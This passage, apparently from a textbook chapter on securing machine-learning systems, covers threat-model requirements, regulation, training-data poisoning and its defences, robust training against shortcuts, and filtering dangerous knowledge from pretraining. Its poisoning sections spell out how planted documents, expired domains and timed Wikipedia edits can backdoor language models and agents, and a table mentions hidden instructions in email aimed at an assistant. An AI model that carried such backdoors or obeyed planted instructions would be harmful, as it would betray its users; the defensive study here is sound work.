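One cause can produce several of these shifts. A new site may bring different scanners, a different share of sick patients and different diagnostic habits. New equipment mainly changes the inputs, while a new population tends to change label frequencies as well. Data can also shift over time, with the seasons or when guidelines change. The system can also change the data used to train its successors. If doctors order a laboratory test only for patients the classifier flags, the cases it misses will be archived as healthy, and the next model will be trained on those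 wrong labels.

### From entries to requirements

An entry in either list becomes a requirement once it has a measure, a threshold and an owner, the person who must act if the system misses the threshold. The figures in this table are invented.

| System | What the team expects | Measure | Threshold | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | A stranger who owns the same product hides instructions in up to 100 messages to one user | Share of 100-message campaigns that get private text to an unapproved address | At most 1% | Engineer in charge of the sending code |
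| Email assistant | An attacker takes over an approved contact's account | Share of campaigns that get mail from other conversations to that contact | At most 5% | Head of security |
| Email assistant | Changed inputs: users write in new languages | Share of meetings booked correctly, by language | At least 95% in each | Product manager |
| Hospital classifier | Changed inputs: a new make of scanner | Share of pneumonia cases caught, by make | At least 90%, on 200 confirmed cases | Head of imaging at each site |
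| Hospital classifier | Changed label frequencies: pneumonia falls to 5% of cases | Share of flags that a radiologist confirms | At least 30% | Lead radiologist |
| Hospital classifier | Changed relation: a new diagnostic guideline | Agreement with radiologists who reread a sample under the guideline | At least 90% within a month | Clinical director |
| Hospital classifier | The system's own influence: doctors test only flagged patients | Share of unflagged patients who get a second reading at random | At least 2% | Data manager |
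| Hospital classifier | A clinic submits false X-rays | Share of files with a valid signature from the scanner and a matching patient record | 100% | Head of IT |

By writing down the measure early, the team learns which records it has to keep, such as the make of scanner that produced each image. The measure also has to match the harm, so the team calculates it separately for each make of scanner and each language.

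Thresholds are harder to set, because no formula determines how many missed cases are acceptable. The hospital might start from how many its radiologists miss without the classifier. The owner, here the head of imaging, needs the authority to act on the answer by switching off the classifier at that site.

### What official texts ask for

Official guidance also places this work at the design stage, but it mostly leaves the builder to set the numbers. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote the NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, partly to give later standards a common vocabulary. It classifies attacks by the learning method, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These categories cover most of a threat model but none of the accidental shifts.

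In November 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly announced the UK-led *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (CISA, 2023). The guidelines advise providers to assess what would happen to users and wider society if an AI component "is compromised or behaves unexpectedly", and to document their decisions. Providers should then consider the threat model when choosing an AI model, and revisit that choice as attacks change. According to the guidelines, secure design will also prevent costly redesigns, but as the previous section explained, this claim has weaker support than its popularity suggests.

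The ETSI standard turns similar advice into requirements. Developers and system operators "shall" analyse threats, and must repeat the analysis whenever they add or change a setting. Their threat models should cover data poisoning and two attacks on privacy: model inversion, which infers sensitive training data from a model's outputs, and membership inference, which determines whether a particular record was in the training data. Developers must tell operators about any threat they can't remove, and operators must tell users. For nearly every principle, the standard names the parties mainly responsible, which gives a starting point for filling in the owner column. It sets no thresholds for attack success, and leaves operators to weigh controls against cost and their own tolerance for risk. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it.

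*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act legally requires providers to design high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their lives. According to the European Commission's summary of the article, providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The summary lists resilience to errors and faults separately from cybersecurity, in which it includes poisoning and adversarial examples. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also separates adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns distribution shift.

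The word "appropriate" is open to interpretation. The *Article 15* checklist from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, calls for judgement on whether accuracy thresholds suit the intended use and whether robustness tests cover all relevant scenarios. A provider with a table like the one above would at least have an answer. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

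These duties don't apply yet because an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products.

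The hospital classifier would probably fall under the later date, as a medical device. Its duties could still change, because the European Union now allows the Commission to limit Article 15 and related requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. The email assistant probably isn't high-risk, unless an employer uses it for a task such as sorting job applications.

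### When attackers ignore the list

Attackers have no reason to stay within a threat model, and most will never see it. Gilmer and colleagues concluded from this that more robustness has "no clear relationship to security" unless the defender is certain of the attacker's limits.

The objection is strongest against limits that nothing enforces. The email assistant's limit of "at most 100 messages per user" holds if the mail server counts messages from all unknown senders together and holds back any beyond 100. If the server only counts messages per address, the limit is an assumption, and an attacker with fifty addresses can exceed it. For each limit, the team can write down what enforces it and, where nothing does, assume that someone will exceed it.

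The wording of a requirement also affects how much it covers. "The assistant ignores hidden text in messages" covers one trick, while "No private text reaches an unapproved address" also covers tricks that nobody has thought of. The team can test the broader requirement only with the attacks it has, so later sections discuss testing with unforeseen attacks and revising the threat model after an incident.

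The table won't cover every attack, however well the team writes it. An attacker who can't get past the assistant may call the user, claim to be from the bank and ask for the reset code. The assistant's developers can't prevent that call, so the bank needs to include it in its own threat model.

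## Protecting the data pipeline from tampering

An attacker with access to the training data can corrupt a model without access to the model itself. People collect, store, label and clean each X-ray before training the hospital classifier on it, and the cycle starts again when the team retrains. An attacker can change something different at each step.

| Step | What an attacker could change | Control that belongs there |
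|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Submit false images, or replace a file on an outside site after someone has approved it | A fingerprint of each file on arrival, a record of its source, a limit per source |
| Storing | Swap, edit or delete files in the archive | Fingerprints kept apart from the files, few accounts with write access |
| Labelling | Flip diagnoses, as a bribed contractor might | The labeller's name beside each label, a second reader for a random sample |
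| Cleaning | Alter the script so that it drops or distorts certain cases | Reviewed code, counts of removed cases by site and diagnosis |
| Training | Load a different dataset, or replace the finished model file | A signature check before training starts, a signed model file |
| Retraining | Feed in misleading corrections through normal use | A waiting period for new data, older versions of data and model |

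Each control also needs an owner. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides security duties among eight roles and makes a data engineer responsible for the pipeline. The section on monitoring returns to poisoning through automatic retraining.

### Files that change after the check

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. Storage costs, privacy and copyright stop the maintainers from distributing the pictures themselves, so each user downloads them from the original sites, sometimes years later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that users had no guarantee of getting the same pictures the maintainer had seen. Domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired one controls what its addresses return.

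*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* estimates that $60 a year would have bought enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned images. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset, and the model they trained on it misclassified a chosen picture as intended 60% of the time. They also bought a few expired domains and logged the requests, which revealed more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

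Datasets built from periodic snapshots are also vulnerable to tampering. Wikipedia's volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before they do so preserves it permanently. The snapshots followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time edits to be captured. Without accounting for bans or limits on editing, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the English articles. Of 35 editions in other languages, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

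Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers of image lists publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, with each address. The download program then discards any file that doesn't match its hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. For Wikipedia, they suggested taking articles in random order, or holding a snapshot back long enough for trusted editors to correct it. Six datasets have since added hashes, but three large datasets released after the paper's first version don't include them.

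Maintainers have to compute each image's hash when they collect the image. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on its release day 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that anyone could buy for less than $1,000 in total. A maintainer who first computed the hashes that day might have recorded an attacker's images as the originals.

Checking hashes also discards good data. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of a dataset of 3.3 million images with a fresh download in 2023. Of the 2.9 million images still online, only 1.1 million matched exactly. Sites resize and re-encode pictures for harmless reasons, and a strict check rejects those pictures too. Some fingerprints tolerate these changes, but an attacker can design a picture to defeat them.

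### How much poison is enough

Earlier work on language models mostly assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a large model that is an enormous amount of text, so size seemed to offer some protection. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers). Half of the models, including all those with 7 or 13 billion parameters, were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or some 260 billion tokens for the largest. The rest were smaller models trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned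 documents through each model's training text.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

Souly and colleagues chose this narrow behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. In smaller experiments, they planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and used fine-tuning to add another that made a chat model comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. The team did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

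In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, then used only clean data to train the resulting models as agents that type commands on a computer. With an ordinary-looking kind of file path as the trigger, the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 13.1% of test prompts for the smallest model (600 million parameters), 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest (4 billion). A rare string of characters was a much less effective trigger, at 10.5% for the largest model. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never misbehaved, and they scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

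The 92.7% figure overstates how often the attack would succeed on a single encounter with the trigger. The attack also used about 100 million poisoned tokens, compared with roughly 420,000 in the 250 documents. Hu and colleagues still saw some successes at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, but nobody has shown that 250 documents reliably produce a backdoor this complex.

An outsider must also get the documents into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, followed simulated web comments through a public data pipeline. They estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a random page would end up in the final data as

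P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in, which is feasible with automated posting. The estimated rate may be too high, since Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real sites and couldn't measure how many comments the sites' defences would block. The filters let planted comments through because they evaluate whole documents, and these comments can appear under good articles.

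Graf and colleagues planted training text that favoured one company over its rival, and found that later training on clean conversations removed most of the effect. Before this training, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of test pairs, against 52.5% for a clean model. Afterwards, the poisoned model's figure was 54.0% and the clean model's was 51.3%. The effect faded more in larger models than in smaller ones. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size, but they planted a command activated by a trigger instead of a general preference, and counted an attack as successful if any of 32 tries worked. Later training on clean data sometimes removes the effect of poison, but a developer can't assume that it will.

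### Hashes, signatures and old versions

A hash protects a file only if the attacker can't replace the hash as well. To guard against this, the person or program responsible for each step uses a secret key to sign a record of the step's inputs, outputs and code, and the next step rejects any input without a valid signature. A chain of these records is called signed provenance.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes how to use one short value to detect tampering anywhere in a dataset of sound recordings. The pipeline computes a hash from each recording's identifier, label and files. It then hashes these values in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one value remains. Flipping a single label changes that recording's hash and every hash computed from it, including the final value. The training program recomputes the final value before it loads any data, and stops if the result differs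 from the signed one. Checking one recording in a dataset of a million takes only about 20 hashes.

Two other designs extend the idea beyond the dataset. *Sentry* (2025) signs datasets and models like software packages, so the signature can be verified at every handover. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) uses public logs and trusted hardware to record a model's whole history, so a vendor can prove what it did without revealing the data.

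These measures guarantee only that the data hasn't changed since someone signed it. If a dishonest contractor flips a diagnosis before the hospital computes its hashes, the pipeline will preserve the wrong label along with the correct ones. Recording the labeller's name doesn't prevent this, but it lets the hospital find the contractor's other labels.

That record is most useful together with versioned data. The hospital saves each version of its dataset under a number, leaves it unchanged, and notes which models were trained on it. Suppose the hospital learns in June that one site has been sending false images since March. It can go back to the February version, add the later images from the other sites, and retrain, using the February model in the meantime. Without versions, it would have to guess which images the current model had learned from.

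Rolling back the data doesn't repair the model, though. The developer of a large language model may train it further on clean text instead of retraining it from scratch. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this worked well against some attacks but not all. In the test by Souly and colleagues, training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data.

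### Checking contents and limiting sources

The team can check the data itself against a schema, which lists the fields that every record must have and the values they may take. The hospital's schema might require a known make of scanner, a patient's age between 0 and 120, a diagnosis from a fixed list, and an average brightness within the range of earlier images. The last rule would catch the faulty conversion program from the first section. The team can also compare each batch with previous ones. If a site's share of pneumonia cases doubles overnight, the team can call the site before adding its images to the training set.

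Schema and range checks work best against accidental errors. An attacker who knows or guesses the rules will send records that satisfy them. For example, a normal-looking X-ray with a false diagnosis passes every check.

Another control limits how much any one source can contribute. Souly and colleagues planted a gibberish backdoor with 250 documents. In a collection of 100 million documents, a cap of 0.01% would allow one source 10,000, forty times that number. A cap meant to prevent backdoors therefore has to be a number of documents rather than a percentage. A cap below 250 would exclude most of Wikipedia, so it makes sense only for unvetted sources.

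Percentages still matter for general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, mixed larger amounts of corrupted text into training data and measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text, on clean documents. The relative increase was roughly

C × (poisoned share)^a

where C and a vary with the model's size and how long it has trained. Keeping the share of bad text low therefore limits the loss of quality, even if it doesn't keep out a backdoor.

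Any cap on how much each source can contribute fails if the attacker can pose as many sources. A spammer with a hundred accounts gets a hundred allowances, and comments that a program posts across the web are attributed to the sites that host them. A cap per account works better if new accounts cost money or have to wait some months before their reports count. For web text, Graf and colleagues suggest stripping out comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, and comparing copies of a page over time to spot new user content. They haven't tested how much poisoned data each measure would stop.

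### Voting among separately trained models

The controls described so far are meant to keep poisoned data out. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits how many predictions poisoned data can change when some gets in. The method splits the training data into k parts that share no examples and trains one model on each part. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example's own contents, so adding or removing other examples can't move it. The k models then vote on how to classify each new input.

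Adding or removing one training example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote. In the worst case that vote moves from the leader to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The prediction therefore can't change as long as the number of added and removed examples is no more than

(leader's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 0 if the leader wins a tie and 1 if the runner-up does.

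Suppose the hospital trains 100 models to choose between pneumonia, another illness and healthy, and 70 vote for pneumonia, 20 for the other illness and 10 for healthy. If 24 votes switch from pneumonia to the other illness, pneumonia still wins 46 to 44. If 25 switch, the two tie at 45. The certificate is therefore 25 if ties go to pneumonia and 24 if they don't.

Adding or removing an example counts as one change. Altering an example counts as two, because its new contents may move it to a different part, which affects both the part it leaves and the part it joins. The same vote is therefore certified against only 12 altered examples under either tie rule. Levine and Feizi's second method covers an attacker who can change labels but not images. It assigns images to parts without using their labels, so each flipped label affects only one part, and the vote is certified against 24 or 25 flips,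 depending on the tie rule.

Each certificate covers a single prediction and guarantees that it is stable, not that it is correct. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the certificate also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

Splitting the data lowers accuracy, because each model sees only a fraction of it. On a standard set of 50,000 small colour photographs, 50 parts gave 70.2% accuracy and a median certificate of nine, meaning that half of the test images had a correct answer certified against at least nine additions or removals. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 55.7% and the median certificate to five, since weaker models disagree more. Handwritten digits are much easier to learn from few examples, and 1,200 parts gave 95.9% accuracy and a median certificate of 448. The method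 for flipped labels did far better on the photographs, with 89.0% accuracy and a median certificate of 392 flips from 1,000 parts, because every model could learn from all the images without their labels.

Later work has improved the certificates. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example in several models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) examines the models as well as their votes, and gets stronger guarantees against flipped labels with fewer partitions. There may be little left to gain, since *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if its conjecture holds and the models learn as efficiently as possible from little data.

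This method is hard to apply to large language models. Even a unanimous vote can't certify protection against more than k/2 planted documents, so covering 250 takes at least 500 models. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model into 500 parts would leave 520 million tokens for each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a 26-million-parameter model, one five-hundredth the size of the original, and all 500 would have to run for every word of an answer. The guarantee also requires that the same data always produce the same model, which is hard to ensure when training runs across thousands of chips. Votes are also hard to count because models that write free text rarely produce identical answers.

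Voting on one token at a time avoids the last problem. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested this with 20 language models, each trained on a separate part of a preference dataset (a record of which of two answers people liked better). An existing attack poisoned 10% of that dataset to make a model bring up a chosen subject. For one subject, the attack's success rate fell from 35.7% against a single model to 1.49% against the 20. The models had only about a billion parameters, and nobody had designed the attack to beat a vote. Partitioning looks more practical for a small, late dataset like this than for pretraining, because the developer can train all the copies from one pretrained model. Any poison from pretraining would then be in every copy, and voting would not protect against it.

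### Untampered data can still be unrepresentative

The hospital could apply all these controls and still have a poor training set. If all its X-rays come from one building, the classifier will learn to rely on the mark that the portable scanner prints in the corner, even if every image has a valid hash and a correct, signed diagnosis. The controls would miss this problem because they detect tampering, and no attacker added the mark.

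Integrity controls can make the problem worse. Carlini and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier research that careless filtering tends to erase the experiences of marginalised people. A rule that drops every page with anonymous comments would remove some propaganda, but also the writing of people who post nowhere else. At the hospital, a rule that rejects unusual brightness might discard most of the images from an older scanner at a poorer clinic.

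To find such gaps, the team has to count its images by scanner, site and age group and compare the counts with the patients at the hospitals that want to use the classifier.

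## Choosing what the model learns from, and when

Suppose the hospital team makes that count and finds that 4,000 of the pneumonia images carry the portable scanner's mark and only 50 don't, though nobody has tampered with the data. Researchers call a cue like the mark, which predicts the answer only in the training data, a shortcut or spurious correlation. The team can give the 50 unmarked images more weight in training, or collect different images. Developers of language models also choose what text to leave out and when in training to use each kind.

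### Training for the worst-served group

Sagawa and colleagues built a test for shortcuts by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. An ordinary image classifier, trained until it labelled every training image correctly, got 97.3% of new images right on average but only 60.0% in its worst group. A classifier of hair colour in celebrity photographs, where few of the blond people were men, scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% in its worst group.

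A group here is one combination of a label and a suspected cue, so the hospital would have four: pneumonia with and without the mark, and healthy with and without it. Group-robust training looks for the parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of [ max over groups g of (average loss on the training examples in g) ]

The largest group loss, which the first section used to measure a finished model, can also guide training. The procedure gives each group a weight, and the weights add up to 1. At each step it picks a group and an example from that group, multiplies the group's weight by e^(step size × loss on the example), and rescales all the weights so they again add up to 1. It then adjusts the model, in proportion to the group's weight, to reduce the loss on that example.

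Suppose the four hospital groups start with equal weights and the step size is 0.01. If the loss stays at 2 for unmarked pneumonia and at 0.1 for each of the other groups, 100 examples from each group raise the weight on unmarked pneumonia from 25% to 69%. The method takes about as long to run as ordinary training.

At first it helped substantially only on the birds, where worst-group accuracy rose from 60.0% to 76.9%. Accuracy stayed at 41.1% on hair colour and rose only from 65.7% to 66.4% on the sentence pairs described in the first section. The networks could memorise the training photos of waterbirds on land without learning to recognise new ones reliably. Because they were large enough to memorise every training example, the loss was close to zero in every group and the weights made little difference.

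The remedy was regularisation, meaning any technique that keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly, such as penalising large parameter values or stopping training early. Under a strong penalty, the plain bird classifier got worse on the rare group, because errors on a few dozen images barely affect an average over thousands. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.7% on the training images and 21.3% on new ones. Group-robust training with the same penalty reached 97.5% on the training images and 84.6% on new ones. On hair colour, the combination raised worst-group accuracy on new images to 86.7%. The penalty didn't help with the sentence pairs, but early stopping raised the worst-group accuracy of group-robust training there to 77.7%.

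Small groups were still easier to memorise. The penalised bird classifier was 15.4 points less accurate on test images than on training images for the smallest group, and 1.0 point less accurate for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant found by trial. With C = 1, a group of 56 gets an extra 0.134 and a group of 3,500 gets 0.017, so training gives the small group more weight. Worst-group accuracy on the birds rose to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

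### Simpler methods that do nearly as well

Simply balancing the groups gets most of this benefit. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared group-robust training with two ways of balancing the data. One samples every group equally often, and the other discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. They report these worst-group accuracies:

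| Training method | Hair colour | Birds | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Equal sampling | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Discarding examples | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group-robust | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group-robust training was clearly better only on the sentence pairs. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suspect this is because the cue in those pairs, a word such as "never", helps with only a small share of the examples. On the birds, discarding examples left 224 of the 4,795 training images but worked as well as any other method. So few were probably enough because the network had already learned from a large general collection of photographs. Discarding was also about seven times as fast as group-robust training.

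The plain classifiers in the table did much better than those of Sagawa and colleagues, whose best plain result on hair colour was 47.8%. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, every method lost 10 to 24 points. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing between models than for training them. The hospital could therefore start by recording which images in its held-out set carry the mark, even if it can't afford to label the whole archive.

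Group-robust training protects only against new mixtures of known groups, and a new hospital's scanner may not belong to any of them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) used seven image collections to test methods designed for unfamiliar sources of data. Each collection was split into domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They left out each domain in turn, trained on the others and tested on the one left out, which took 45,900 networks in total. None of the eight methods beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average. With settings chosen on held-out images from the training domains, plain training scored 67.0% and group-robust training 65.5%.

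Their plain training also beat the results earlier papers had reported for special methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this mainly to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (randomly altering the training images). They describe augmentation as a way of removing features. Random cropping, for example, would cut the hospital's corner mark out of many images. Augmentation helps only if the alterations disrupt the shortcut, which no one can be sure of in advance. Each special method likewise assumes that something stays the same across domains, and no one can test that assumption without data from the new domain.

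Using labelled images from the new domain to choose settings raised the score of plain training by about two points, more than any special method did. A small labelled sample from the new site may therefore help the hospital more than a cleverer training method.

These results come from networks that are small by current standards. Many developers now start from models pretrained on much broader data, which may prevent some of the failures these methods are meant to correct.

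### Why CLIP coped better with new images

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was an early example of the benefit of broad data. It learned from 400 million images and their captions from the web. When researchers collected a new version of the standard ImageNet photograph test, most classifiers lost about 12 points of accuracy on it, but CLIP lost only 6, an improvement that years of work on new algorithms hadn't come close to achieving.

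Models that do better on the original test also tend to do better on the new one, so a fair comparison has to subtract this effect. Researchers plot many ordinary classifiers, fit a curve β that predicts accuracy on the new test from accuracy on the old one, and calculate

effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − β(accuracy on the original test)

If classifiers that score 75% on the original test typically score 63% on the new one, a classifier that scores 75% and 69% has an effective robustness of 6 percentage points.

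Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five explanations for CLIP's advantage: the number of images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the training objective of matching images to captions. To test the effect of the captions, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one model on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with class labels. The captions made no difference to effective robustness.

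They also ran the reverse experiment, turning the captions of a large collection of web photographs into class labels by matching words, then discarding the text. Across their experiments, large gains in effective robustness came only from changing the source of the images. Earlier studies had already ruled out the number of images as the cause, because training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Captions helped CLIP indirectly, by letting OpenAI use varied web images without paying anyone to label them consistently.

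The experiments on captions used weak models. The best one trained on the Flickr text got only 31.5% on ImageNet, so applying the result to large models requires some extrapolation. Swapping one collection for another shows that the choice of images matters, but collections differ in more than diversity. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question. There is good evidence that the data matters, but weaker evidence that diversity is the reason.

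If X-rays behave like photographs, another 10,000 images from the first hospital would raise accuracy everywhere but wouldn't close the gap between hospitals. A smaller set from several other hospitals might close it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Data broad enough to prepare a language model for most requests also includes material its developer may not want it to learn. As an earlier section explained, neither fine-tuning nor outside classifiers can reliably contain such knowledge once a model's weights are public. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer who plans to publish a model's weights can keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge. They chose biology relevant to weapons, and measured the model's knowledge of it with questions harmless enough to publish.

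Their filter has two stages. A language model first extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject. A program looks for these terms in every training document and keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which is more than 91% of the documents. The rest go to a small text classifier, trained on 198,184 examples, which separates documents about the subject from those that only use some of the same words. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train the language model.

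O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Training had a main phase of 500 billion tokens of general text and a final phase of 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialist material. For one filtered model, they used only the keyword stage and discarded every document it flagged. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. For another, they used the same keyword filter in the main phase but both stages in the final phase, which removed only 4.96% of the documents in that phase. To keep the total at 550 billion tokens, they repeated some of the remaining text when training the filtered models.

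The standard test of what the models knew has four answers per question, and always choosing the longest one scores 46%. The team therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model scores each answer separately and can't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense.

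The study compared filtering with circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Before any tampering, the two worked about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better on the harder version.

The difference appeared when the team attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 documents. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by methods applied after training could resist. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, with no particular focus on biology, quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

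O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. The attack took 17 hours on two specialised chips, and an attacker who can do that could run it for longer. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time, since the public test and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to produce. Once someone has assembled and shared such a collection, other attackers can use it without having to produce their own.

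### What a filtered model can still do

Filtering removes knowledge from the model but doesn't stop it from using knowledge that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone with the summary of the right scientific paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. A model connected to a search engine could therefore recover much of what the filter removed, although a person with the same search engine might not need the model.

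Circuit breaking did stop models from using the summaries, and combining it with filtering resisted a wider range of attacks than either method alone. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summary.

A company that keeps its weights private could benefit from the model's ability to use supplied text. The company could keep sensitive biology in a separate database and connect the model to it only for users it trusts. This would make the early decision to filter less restrictive, because the company could restore access without another training run.

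The tests covered only one subject and fairly weak models without chat training. They used multiple-choice questions, which are weak evidence of whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work. Stronger attacks may exist, so the measured resistance is an upper limit on how well the safeguard would hold.

Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing unwanted behaviour. In earlier studies, models trained without toxic or generally harmful text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns a precise fact from a small number of documents, so removing them removes the fact. A tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime needs no precise knowledge, and a model may need examples of bad behaviour to recognise it. The email assistant's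 main weakness is behavioural, since obeying an instruction hidden in a message requires no special facts.

Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) gives figures for a filter that removed over 8% of its training data, about the same share as the keyword filter above. It caught 98% of the unwanted material, but only 44% of what it removed was unwanted. The paper favours gradient routing, which directs what the model learns from flagged examples into a chosen set of parameters that the developer can later delete. Some of what the model learns from unflagged examples on the same subject also ends up in those parameters, so the method can tolerate more labelling errors than filtering can.

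Finer filtering may also reduce the waste of useful text. A useful document can contain one dangerous paragraph, and a model can learn from short passages. For example, an early language model picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. In one version, the model could read the unwanted tokens as context but didn't learn to predict them. The other version also replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

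Researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

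Rathi and Radford measure the effect in terms of wasted computation. Their largest model with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation. For document filtering, the factor was about 30, and both factors grew with model size. The measure somewhat overstates the effectiveness of token filtering, because the filter specifically keeps the model from being trained to predict medical text, but the exam results support the same conclusion. Nobody has shown that the trend continues in models hundreds of times larger.

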